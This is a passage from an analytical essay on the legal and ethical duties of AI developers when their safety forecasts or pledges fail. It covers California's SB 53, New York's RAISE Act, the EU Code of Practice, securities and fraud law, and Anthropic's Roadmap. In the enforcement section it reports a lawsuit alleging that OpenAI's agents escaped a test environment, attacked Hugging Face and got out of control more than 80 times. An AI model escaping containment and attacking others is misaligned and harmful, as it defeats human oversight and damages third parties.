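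Missing a Roadmap goal would therefore not breach SB 53 by itself. Missing the goal on automated attack investigations, for example, would be a breach if the compliance framework also required a system for them by the same date.

The Attorney General could argue that the RSP is a framework too, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. But Anthropic could miss a public goal and still comply with the RSP. The Attorney General would have a stronger case if Anthropic hid the miss, because Anthropic has committed to reporting missed goals.

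The ban on false statements is much broader than the duty to comply, because it isn't limited to any particular document. If Anthropic announced in a blog post that its "eyes on everything" monitoring was complete when it knew important records were missing, it could be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Admitting that it had missed the goal would be safer than making that claim.

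Large developers must also make regular statements that the state can test. With each new or substantially modified model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework. They must also assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

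A developer that can be fined for breaking its framework has reason to fill it with things it is sure to do and put its ambitions in another document. Anthropic gives a different reason for the separation. It wants to keep the RSP focused on its most important measures instead of covering every legal obligation. That is plausible, and a Roadmap full of legally binding goals would probably be much less ambitious. Still, the fines apply to the separate legal framework, which is less widely read than the RSP.

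### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose duties apply from 1 January 2027, copies California's duty to comply, its ban on false statements and its exception almost word for word. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California | New York |
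|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that it happened |
| Who can sue for penalties | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |

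The requirement to give details may prove the most useful difference, since a vague framework is hard to violate. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and large developers will fund the office.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million. If a developer released three models without a report that its framework required, and courts counted three violations, it would owe at most $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. A $1 million fine would be 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The embarrassment of losing such a case would probably harm them more than the fine.

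### Europe's compulsory forecast

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers make a forecast of the "X by Y" kind. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. Signatories divide risk into tiers, usually by model capability, and describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. They must then estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached.

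Developers can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. They must justify the estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

The Code doesn't penalise a developer just because its estimate proves wrong. A developer that estimated 2028 and reached the tier in 2027 would have complied with this part of the Code if it had good grounds for its estimate, but not if it had picked a date without any analysis. Either way, it would have to reassess its framework, which the Code requires at least once a year and sooner if there is reason to think it is no longer adequate.

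If a model reaches a tier earlier than forecast, the developer's other duties still apply. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The Code therefore combines a forecast with a commitment about what happens if the forecast fails, as the invented developer's rewritten clause did. The Code's weakness is that developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, though they have to justify them to the European Commission.

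Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The fines are for breaching the Act or giving the Commission misleading information. Breaking the Code is therefore not automatically an offence, but a signatory that breaks it loses its easiest way of showing that it complied with the Act. The public may never see the estimates, because signatories have to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

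### What investors can sue over

Investors have their own reason to care about safety statements, since a serious accident or an unplanned pause could cost a developer a lot of money. US securities law has covered failed corporate forecasts for decades, and its rules are fairly lenient.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour, a protection from private lawsuits, for forward-looking statements. A company can qualify in two main ways. It can label the statement as forward-looking and add meaningful cautions about the important factors that could change the result. It also qualifies if investors fail to prove that it actually knew the statement was false or misleading. Many courts treat these as alternatives, so meaningful cautions may protect even a forecast that the company did not believe. But a caution is not meaningful if the company warns that something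 might happen when it knows it already has.

The Act's definition of a forward-looking statement includes management's plans and objectives for future operations. It therefore covers "we expect to finish the monitoring system by January" and probably also "we will finish the monitoring system by January." SB 53 treats forecasts and pledges differently, but where investors are concerned, the Act may treat a broken safety pledge like any other failed plan.

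The safe harbour does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, known as an initial public offering (IPO), or companies that do not yet have to file regular public reports. It also does not stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government's securities regulator, from bringing a case. A developer preparing to go public therefore has to rely on older rules made by judges. In a 1993 case about bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, an appeals court held that the prospectus had not misled investors by expressing a belief that the casino would earn enough to repay its debts, because it had also warned them in detail about the risks.

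The Supreme Court set the main rule on opinions in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, said when it sold shares that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued it over payments from drug manufacturers, and investors claimed the statement was untrue. The court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that make it misleading. The court's example of such an omission was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

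The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's November filing about automated research. The filing states a fact when it says Anthropic had determined that it had met its threshold, and an opinion when it says what Anthropic expected from future models. Investors could not win a case over that opinion just by showing that progress later slowed. They would have a better case if staff had told the company's leaders that the expectation was baseless and the filing had left this out.

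Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, which concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reported in June 2026 that the company was expected to file for an IPO within weeks. If OpenAI describes its safeguards in a prospectus, investors will be able to sue over false statements there without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But they could recover only their own losses, and people harmed by an unsafe model would need a different kind of claim.

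### Promises made without any intention of keeping them

Fraud requires a false statement about an existing fact, so a broken promise is not fraud by itself. But a promise can contain a false statement about what the person making it intends to do. In the English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a company's directors invited people to lend the company money, saying it would pay for improvements to the buildings, horses and vans, and a trade in fish. The directors really wanted the money to pay off pressing debts. A lender sued for deceit and won because the directors had misstated their present intention, which Lord Justice Bowen treated as a fact.

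California has the same rule in its Civil Code, which lists a promise made without any intention of performing it as a form of fraud. The state's Supreme Court has held that breaking a promise does not by itself prove that the speaker never intended to keep it. In 1991, a lower court refused to extend the rule to promises made carelessly.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to the team. Reports that the team never got that share suggest that OpenAI broke the pledge. To prove fraud, someone would need evidence that OpenAI didn't intend to keep the pledge when it made it, such as a budget approved that month that had already assigned the chips elsewhere. No such evidence is public. The person suing would also have to show that they relied on the pledge and lost something as a result, as a researcher might if she had turned down a better-paid job to join the team.

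The rule also applies to forecasts, because a person who predicts something she doesn't expect misstates her present belief. If the hypothetical developer's leaders privately thought the deception test had a 10 per cent chance of being ready in time, they were lying when they published the forecast, and would have been lying even if the test had been ready in time.

### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. The most important case about a developer's safety statements relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds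 of agents.

The state makes two claims. The first, that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, doesn't depend on what the company told anyone. The second is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the California Department of Justice, OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and with constant oversight, but in the preceding weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

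Those assurances are claims about the present, so the state has to show that they were likely to deceive the public. It doesn't need to prove that OpenAI broke a promise or made a bad forecast. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the company knew of those incidents when it gave its assurances, it will have difficulty defending them.

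The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53, but the court may count many violations if a statement reached many people. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits they produced. Such an order could matter far more than the fines. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

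The state's choice of the older laws makes sense. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, and a court might doubt that assurances about a test environment concerned a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold. The state could still use SB 53 later, since the California Department of Justice says in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

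At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices without proving that a company intended to deceive, but the deception must matter to customers' decisions. It has often used this power against companies that broke their privacy policies. In 2004, it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, of renting out customers' details after promising not to. The company later changed its policy to allow this and applied the change to details it had already collected. It settled and gave up the $4,608 it had made from the rentals.

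The sum was tiny, but the case is a useful precedent for judging a safety pledge that a developer rewrites after the duty has arisen. The FTC would find it harder to bring a case over a safety pledge than over a privacy policy, because it would have to show that customers cared about the pledge when they chose the product. A privacy policy concerns the customer's own data, whereas a pledge about internal testing mostly protects other people.

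The White House Accord is not legally enforceable. A signatory that never hired an external auditor would break a public commitment but not the law. But if it told customers or investors that it had hired one, they or the government could take legal action against it over the false statement.

### Two failures under each regime

Suppose the invented developer is a large company that has signed both the Code and the accord, and its legally required framework contains its two original sentences. The research capability arrived before the deception test, contrary to the developer's forecast, which it had believed and had good evidence for. The developer also published a risk report three days late. The table shows the likely results.

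| Regime | The failed forecast | The late report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No violation | Failure to comply with its framework; up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | No violation | Up to $1 million, or $3 million if it has violated the Act before |
| EU Code and AI Act | No violation, but it must reassess its framework and may proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Probably a failure to implement its framework, which could contribute to a fine under the Act |
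| Securities law | No liability | No liability for lateness alone |
| FTC and Unfair Competition Law | Unlikely to be deceptive | Possibly deceptive, if customers cared about the pledge |
| Fraud | None | None, if it meant to keep the pledge |
| White House Accord | Not covered | No legal penalty |

If investigators found a memo from the week before the forecast was published in which the head of research put the chance of success at 10 per cent, the company could no longer claim good faith under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Investors could argue that the company had not held the opinion it published, and anyone who had relied on the forecast and lost money could sue for fraud.

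A careless forecast is the hardest case because the regimes treat it differently. Suppose there was no memo, and the developer believed its forecast but had done no analysis. It would lose SB 53's exception, which requires reasonableness as well as good faith. It would probably have broken the Code if it had also estimated its risk tiers without analysis. A listed company could still use the securities safe harbour, since it did not know the forecast was false. In an IPO, investors could argue under *Omnicare* that the company had misled them by implying that it had investigated. A developer can protect itself under all these laws by keeping a dated record of the evidence behind each forecast and of any staff who disagreed.

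## What is owed when a forecast fails and no commitment was broken

A developer whose honest, careful forecast fails has usually broken no law and no promise. It may still owe something to the people who believed the forecast, and to others who never heard of it but are affected when it fails. How much it owes depends largely on what the developer and its audience did because they expected the forecast to come true.

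### The case for owing nothing

A forecaster does not promise to be right. If the invented developer gives its deception test a 70 per cent chance of being ready in time, it has also announced a 30 per cent chance that the test will be late, so a legislator who relies on the forecast has been warned. Readers of Anthropic's Roadmap have even less reason to complain about its goals if one is missed, because the company says that they are not hard commitments.

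Forecasts are also useful to people who get them for free, and a developer that was held responsible for every failed forecast would have good reason to stop publishing them. People don't expect a weather forecaster who gave a 30 per cent chance of rain to compensate those who got wet.

The developer therefore does not owe anyone the result it predicted. But unlike a weather forecaster, who has no control over the rain, the developer is building the model that makes the deception test necessary, and it may have used the forecast to justify doing so. It will also be the first to know that the test is running late.

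In her foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". She says this applies in all cases, including when success depends on other organisations.

### Scanlon's principles

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon treats promises as one part of a wider responsibility for the expectations we raise in other people. Three of his principles are relevant to failed forecasts.

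- **Due care.** We must take care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about what we will do, when we have good reason to believe that they would suffer significant loss by relying on them.
- **Loss prevention.** If we have intentionally or negligently led someone to expect that we will do something, and have good reason to believe that the person will suffer significant loss if we don't, we must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss.
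- **Fidelity.** If we deliberately assure someone that we will do something, knowing that the person wants the assurance, and both sides understand all this, we must do it unless the person releases us or we have some special justification.

Suppose a woman tells her neighbour that she expects to drive to the hospital on Friday, knowing that he has an appointment there and will cancel his taxi. Due care requires her to check her diary before she speaks. If her plans change on Wednesday, loss prevention requires her to tell him while he can still book another taxi, but she doesn't have to drive. If she had told him that he could count on her, she would have to drive even if she could warn him in time.

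A developer that publishes a forecast is usually in the same position as the woman who said what she expected to do. It hasn't given the assurance that fidelity requires, especially if it has said the forecast is not a commitment. But it does intend people to form expectations. Anthropic says in its Roadmap that policymakers and customers should be aware of where safety practices are heading. If Anthropic knows that some of them are relying on the Roadmap to make plans, it should warn them when the direction changes.

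The principles do not fit AI forecasts perfectly, because Scanlon's wording concerns expectations about what the speaker will do, and whether a deception test exists is a fact about the world. Extending the principles to such forecasts seems reasonable when the speaker knows much more than the listener and is doing much of the work being forecast. It would be far less reasonable if the developer were only passing on a guess about a university's research.

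A bigger gap is that the principle of loss prevention doesn't protect people who have never read the forecast. They have no expectation to disappoint, but a dangerous model could hurt them as badly as anyone. The developer's duty to them has to come from a more general requirement to justify the risks it imposes on other people. That requirement is closer to the main idea of Scanlon's book, that we should act on principles nobody could reasonably reject.

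### Accounts that separate promises from expectations

Other philosophers think Scanlon misclassifies promises. In *Promises and Obligations* (1977), Joseph Raz argues that to promise is to communicate an intention to take on an obligation by that very act. On his account, promising is therefore a power people have to bind themselves, and they do not use that power just by raising an expectation, however firm.

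David Owens reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012). He distinguishes our interest in information about what other people will do from our interest in authority over what they may do. A promise serves the interest in authority. The person who receives it can insist that the speaker keep it or release the speaker from it, and the promise may bind even if that person never expected the speaker to keep it.

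On either view, a failed forecast doesn't create the kind of duty a promise does. The public never acquired the authority to insist that Anthropic meet its alignment goal, so Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to drop it. Scanlon would probably agree, since Anthropic had expressly declined to give the assurance that would create a duty under his principle of fidelity.

Under either account, people still have the ordinary duties not to deceive others, to take care with information others will act on, and not to endanger them without good reason. The woman with the car should still phone her neighbour, whichever theory of promising is correct. The disagreement matters more for the spoken assurances about Anthropic's old pause pledge, because it is unclear whether employees were describing the company's intentions or making a commitment on its behalf.

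### What the developer should do

These ordinary duties support five specific ones. A developer whose forecast fails should say so promptly, explain why it failed, correct other statements that depended on it, reopen decisions based on it, and protect people who relied on it.

"Promptly" should mean early enough for listeners to change their plans. Suppose the legislature votes on 10 June, and the invented developer realises on 1 May that its deception test will almost certainly miss the capability it was meant for. An announcement on 1 May gives the legislator nearly six weeks to put a testing requirement back into her bill, while one on 1 July comes too late for her to change it before the vote. The developer therefore shouldn't wait until the forecast has formally failed.

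An explanation helps listeners decide how far to trust the developer's other forecasts. The test may be late because the research was hard, because managers moved the staff, or because nobody had asked the researchers for an estimate. Only the last reason shows that the original forecast was careless. Comparing forecasters can help separate bad luck from bad judgement. After the Bank of England badly underestimated inflation, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. In *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks had done about as badly. He still recommended extensive improvements.

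A developer can easily neglect its duty to correct other statements that depended on the forecast, because people forget which ones did. The Next Web reported that Anthropic did correct its February estimate of biological weapons risk after discovering the gap in its classifiers.

Anthropic has been less thorough with its Roadmap. In a passage dated February 2026, it says its methods are good enough to make the case that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models is "very low (though not negligible)". In August, according to Axios, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. When Anthropic revised the Roadmap page in October, it left the February passage there without a note. Because it is dated, the passage is accurate as a record of Anthropic's view in February, but it could easily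 mislead a reader who wants to know the current risk. A one-line note linking to the August estimate would fix this.

A developer can usually protect people who relied on its forecast without compensating them for every loss. If customers had planned to use the deception test in a hospital, the developer might help them find another test, keep an older model available or delay a change that would leave them exposed. People who understood the uncertainty should bear some of the loss themselves, but less if the developer encouraged them to rely on the forecast or made it carelessly.

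### Reopening the decision

The duty to reopen decisions matters most, because it affects people whom an apology or a notice would not help. If the developer started training a powerful model because it expected a safeguard to be ready in time, it loses that reason when the forecast fails. It may have other reasons to continue, but it must show that they are good enough without the safeguard.

A rough calculation shows how much can change. Let the benefit of running the model for its first year be 10 units, and the expected harm of running it for that year without a deception test be 30. To keep the sums simple, assume that the harm with a test is close to zero. If the developer thinks the test has an 80 per cent chance of being ready, the expected result of going ahead is

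10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4.

It has a reasonable case for starting. If it then learns that the test will not be ready, the expected result becomes 10 − 30 = −20, and that case no longer holds. This can happen without anyone having made a mistake at the start.

The break-even probability comes from setting the expected result to zero:

10 − (1 − p) × 30 = 0, so p = 2/3.

The developer should therefore reopen the decision when its estimate drops below about 67 per cent, which may be many months before the test is due. Real harms are far harder to measure than those in this example, but a developer can still write down at the outset how unlikely the safeguard would have to become before it would reconsider. This takes less work than writing a full fallback clause, and the developer can do it for every major safeguard.

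The developer also has a bad incentive when it makes this calculation, because it receives much of the benefit while most of the harm would fall on other people. If it received all 10 units of benefit and bore only a tenth of the 30 units of harm, it would expect to gain 10 − 3 = 7 units without running any test, and would never see a reason to stop. The people who review the decision should therefore include someone with no stake in finishing the model, and they should publish enough of their reasoning for the people at risk to challenge it.

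By the time a forecast fails, the developer may have spent most of the training budget. That spending is no reason to continue, but finishing a nearly complete model costs much less than starting one. When the developer reopens the decision, it could abandon the project. It could also reasonably finish the model and leave it unused, if the training itself was safe and it could store the model securely. Or it could let a small team study the model under close supervision. The developer should pick an option it could defend to someone who had never been told that a test was coming.

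If a developer carries on at full speed while a committee takes three months to consider whether it should, the developer has in effect decided to continue. When the danger is serious and the delay would be short, the developer should suspend any use of the model that the missing safeguard was meant to make safe until the review is over. Releasing a model's weights to the public needs the most caution because it can't be undone.

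Anthropic's alignment goal, now in its archive of previous goals, included a small version of this procedure. Its Responsible Scaling Officer could let staff start using a new internal model before the alignment audit was complete, but Anthropic then had to finish the audit and seek another approval within a reasonable period. The early approval relied on a forecast that the audit would soon be done, and the second approval meant Anthropic would have to reconsider whether staff could use the model. "Reasonable" is too vague, and a fixed date after which staff lost access would have been better.

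Anthropic has also shown that a large company can postpone a training run. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The company did so because it had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet first, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to help meet them. Dario Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

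Amodei said the delay was not a response to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic therefore reopened the decision voluntarily, and the delay doesn't show what it would do after a forecast failed. But it weakens the claim that competition makes even a short delay impossible.

In the same essay, Amodei made all of Anthropic's work depend on a forecast. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the right attitude to a failed forecast, but the belief is so broad that no single setback would refute it. Even a series of late safeguards might not change it, because the company could always expect the next one to work. It would help if Anthropic listed a few results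 that would make it less confident and said what it would reconsider after each.

### How much each duty requires

How much the five duties require of the developer depends on how carefully it made the forecast, how much it encouraged people to rely on the forecast, and how much risk falls on people who never agreed to bear it.

| Duty | If the forecast was careless | If people relied on it heavily | If it exposed people who never agreed to the risk |
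|---|---|---|---|
| Say so promptly | Admit the carelessness as well as the failure | Speak before they have to act | Tell governments and the public as well as customers |
| Explain why | Describe how staff made the forecast | Give them enough detail to make new plans | Give outsiders enough evidence to judge the remaining risk |
| Correct other statements | Check every forecast made in the same way | Start with the statements they are using | Start with the risk estimates |
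| Reopen decisions | Bring in people who did not make the forecast | Count the cost to them of a sudden change | Hold back unless the case stands without the forecast |
| Protect people | Bear more of the losses | Offer notice and alternatives | Reduce the danger itself |

When a forecast fails, even a very careful developer has to reopen any decision that relied on it. The developer's care affects how much we should blame it, but a model without the predicted safeguard is equally dangerous either way.

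Consent matters most for bystanders. Investors who bought shares when Anthropic went public in November accepted some risk that its plans would fail, in return for a possible profit. Someone in another country who has never used an AI model didn't agree to any such trade. A notice on a company website also does little to help her, because reading it doesn't enable her to avoid the model.

A developer owes very little for a small failure. If Anthropic had finished its internal report on data retention a week late, almost nobody outside the company would have made plans around it, so one sentence in the Roadmap's list of updates would have been enough. If a deception test were late for a model already doing research, the developer would owe everything in the table.

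### The Bank of England's open letter

The British government has given the Bank of England a target of 2 per cent for consumer price inflation. If inflation rises above 3 per cent or falls below 1 per cent, the Bank's governor has to write an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister.

In the letter, the governor has to cover:

1. why inflation has moved away from the target, and the outlook for it;
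2. what the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee is doing in response;
3. when the committee expects inflation to return to the target;
4. how it has weighed inflation against the effect on output in deciding how large a deviation to accept and for how long;
5. how its approach meets the government's objectives for monetary policy.

If inflation is still more than a percentage point away from the target after three months, the governor of the Bank of England writes to the Chancellor again. The Bank publishes the letters, and the Chancellor replies in public.

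An inflation target is much like a public goal, because the Bank of England is supposed to pursue it but can't guarantee it. If inflation misses the target by enough, the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor, even if the Bank wasn't at fault. Mervyn King wrote the first one in April 2007, almost ten years after the requirement began, when inflation had reached 3.1 per cent. He mainly blamed energy and food prices and expected inflation to fall back within months, which it did.

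The design has several useful features that AI developers could copy. An outside body, the Office for National Statistics, publishes the figure that triggers the letter, so the governor can't avoid writing by deciding that inflation has "broadly" stayed on target. The letter is due even if everyone already knows about the miss. It must also include a new forecast of when inflation will return to target, and readers can check that forecast against the next letter.

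The committee must also say what it is doing now, which comes close to a duty to reopen decisions. It doesn't have to raise interest rates after every miss, and often shouldn't, but it must justify its policy given the new circumstances.

The invented developer could write something similar after its deception test fell behind:

> In March we gave our deception test a 70 per cent chance of being ready before our models could do a month of research alone. We now put it at 20 per cent. The method works on small models but fails on our newest one, and we had not tried it at that size. We have withdrawn the statement in our June risk report that relied on the test. Our models will stop doing unsupervised research today, and a panel with two outside members will decide by 30 September whether they may resume. Customers who had planned to use the test can contact us for help choosing another. We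 will report again in three months.

This would take an afternoon to write. The hard part is stopping the research.

### Emissions targets that disappeared

Companies' climate targets show what tends to happen without such a rule. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Nature Climate Change, 2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies whose greenhouse gas emissions targets ended in 2020.

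| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Failed | 88 | 8% |
| Target disappeared from the company's disclosures | 320 | 31% |

More than three times as many targets disappeared as openly failed. A company might drop a target for an innocent reason, such as a merger, so we can't ignore the missing targets or count them all as failures. Among the 721 companies with known results, 12 per cent failed. If every company whose target disappeared had also failed, the failure rate for the whole group would be 39 per cent.

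Even the companies that openly failed suffered little for it. The researchers found press coverage of only three of the 88 failures. They found no significant effect on share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals on the environment. Yet media coverage and ratings had improved when companies first announced their targets.

AI developers have much the same opportunity, since journalists pay more attention to a new safety plan than to a deadline in it that passes two years later. Anthropic's public archive already makes it harder for its goals to disappear unnoticed. But the archive only preserves what the company wrote, so someone still has to ask what happened to each goal and what should be done as a result.

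### Anthropic's reporting duties

Several rules in the RSP together serve part of the purpose of the governor's letter. Besides posting updates on its Roadmap goals, Anthropic must address in each Risk Report any changes to the Roadmap and "any cases where we failed to meet our goals". Retiring a goal is a change, so Anthropic has to address it even if it doesn't regard the goal as missed.

Anthropic must either keep to the safeguards described in a Risk Report or report noteworthy changes. This rule also covers safeguards it plans to introduce shortly. The next report must discuss how the changes affect the overall level of risk. Anthropic also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

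These commitments cover part of what a developer owes after a forecast fails, and they are strongest on disclosure. But the policy commits Anthropic only to "address" missed goals, so a single sentence might be enough. Anthropic doesn't have to give a reason, a new date or a list of the decisions affected.

The RSP also allows long delays in addressing a missed goal. If Anthropic had missed one on 16 July, the day after the period covered by the August Risk Report ended, it could have waited almost seven months to address it in the next report. The separate duty to provide updates on the Roadmap has no deadline. Anthropic has posted updates sooner than the RSP requires, and it could easily promise to post one within 14 days of each target date.

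The closest thing to a rule about reopening decisions applies when Anthropic starts using a model internally between Risk Reports. The next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable in light of noteworthy new information. This is a good rule, but it concerns whether the original decision was reasonable, and a decision that was reasonable in May can still be a bad one to continue in November.

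For each missed goal, Anthropic could also ask whether it had assumed the goal would be met when it judged that the benefits justify the risks. It raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August, and Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Readers are entitled to know whether Anthropic weighed the benefits again against the higher risk or only changed the label it gives that risk.

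### The explanation for the retired goal

The governor's letter gives a useful list of things to look for in Anthropic's 19 October update on its retired goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution".

| What readers need to know | What Anthropic told them |
|---|---|
| What fell short | It tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended, and no longer routinely ran its check on training data |
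| Why | The check had found nothing that existing reviews missed; it gave no reason for the limited testing |
| What this means for risk | Nothing stated |
| What it will do instead | Reflect on which alignment goals are most effective, and keep updating the public Constitution |
| By when | No date for new goals or for the promised publication |
| Which decisions it will look at again | None mentioned |

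Anthropic deserves credit for the first two rows. But it didn't identify the existing reviews that had made the check on training data unnecessary, so readers can't tell whether those reviews would catch the same problems in future.

The explanation doesn't cover why the testing fell short. Staff may have found it unproductive, had too little time before releases, or moved to more urgent work. The reason matters because unproductive testing may call for better methods, whereas a lack of time would suggest that Anthropic was releasing models faster than it could examine them.

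It is also unclear which parts of the goal survive. The old text said Anthropic would audit any significantly more capable model before releasing it, and certain internal models within a reasonable period. It also described the second approval for models already used internally. In October, Anthropic undertook "at a minimum" only to keep the public Constitution up to date. It presumably means to continue the audits, which its Roadmap still mentions. But it should say whether it still requires the second approval, because that was the part of the goal that would reopen a decision.

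Other documents still depend on a goal that Anthropic has retired. In the RSP, Anthropic's plan for the automated research threshold includes systematic alignment assessments, with attacks on its own auditing methods. Entries like this one only summarise plans made elsewhere, and the retired goal was the most detailed of those plans. Twenty-two days after retiring it, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Anthropic may be doing everything the plan describes, but readers can no longer find the details among its current goals.

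The RSP also says the Roadmap will describe concrete plans in four areas, including alignment. Since October, the alignment section has had no goal of its own with a target date. The "eyes on everything" goal partly fills this gap. The RSP says that project will use AI to look for training processes or data that are out of line with the Constitution, which sounds a lot like the discontinued check. If Anthropic has moved the work there, saying so would have made the retirement look much more reasonable.

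The shortfall also matters for the August Risk Report. Anthropic argued there that its models were unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice, partly because its alignment assessment had found none. That argument relied on work done by July, so the October announcement doesn't refute it. But the goal was meant to strengthen such arguments by testing the methods behind them, so readers now have less reason to expect the next report to rest on much more thorough testing.

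By late November, no later Risk Report had added to the explanation, and Anthropic did not yet owe one. Outside review was also unlikely to fill the gap so soon. The day after the retirement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based solely on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

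Anthropic told the public that it had fallen short of its goal and gave about half of the explanation. It did not trace the effects on its other statements or decisions. That is much better than silently dropping the goal, but well below what the Bank of England must do when inflation reaches 3.1 per cent. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic could make up most of the difference by explaining why testing was limited and how that affects the case for low risk, listing the audits that continue, and setting a date for new alignment goals.

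### Whether these duties would silence developers

Karnofsky's complaint that the old pause pledge distorted Anthropic's risk assessments suggests an objection to these duties. A developer that must explain itself and reopen decisions after each failed forecast may write vague forecasts or none at all.

The objection is a strong one against penalties for being wrong. A fine for each missed goal would soon lead a developer to fill its Roadmap with internal reports and other easy tasks. The duties to announce and explain a failure are much lighter, and a developer with a good reason has little to fear from giving it. Critics can help by treating candour differently from concealment. Mowshowitz, who is often hard on Anthropic, admits that he was wrong to be sceptical about its Risk Reports. The August report slightly improved his opinion of the company, provided it was not leaving out the worst.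 Other readers will have seen only a headline about rising risks, so the reward for candour is uncertain.

Removing every consequence would not produce honesty either. The companies in the emissions study faced almost no consequences, and 320 of their targets disappeared. Suppose a company weighs the embarrassment of admitting a failure against that of being caught hiding it. If outsiders discover hidden failures as rarely as the press covered the open ones, 3 times in 88, being caught would have to be about 29 times as embarrassing as admitting the failure before honesty became the better choice. It is easier to raise the chance of discovery than to make the embarrassment 29 times worse. A public list of goals with fixed reporting dates raises that chance with little effort, since anyone can see when an entry is missing.

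The Bank of England's example is encouraging but limited. Its governors have kept publishing forecasts despite the letters, including during the long run of letters after inflation rose in 2021. But the government sets the Bank's target, so the Bank can't make it vaguer to avoid explaining a miss. Because a developer sets its own goals and could make them vaguer, it should commit to publishing goals with dates and clear tests of success, as well as to explaining its failures.

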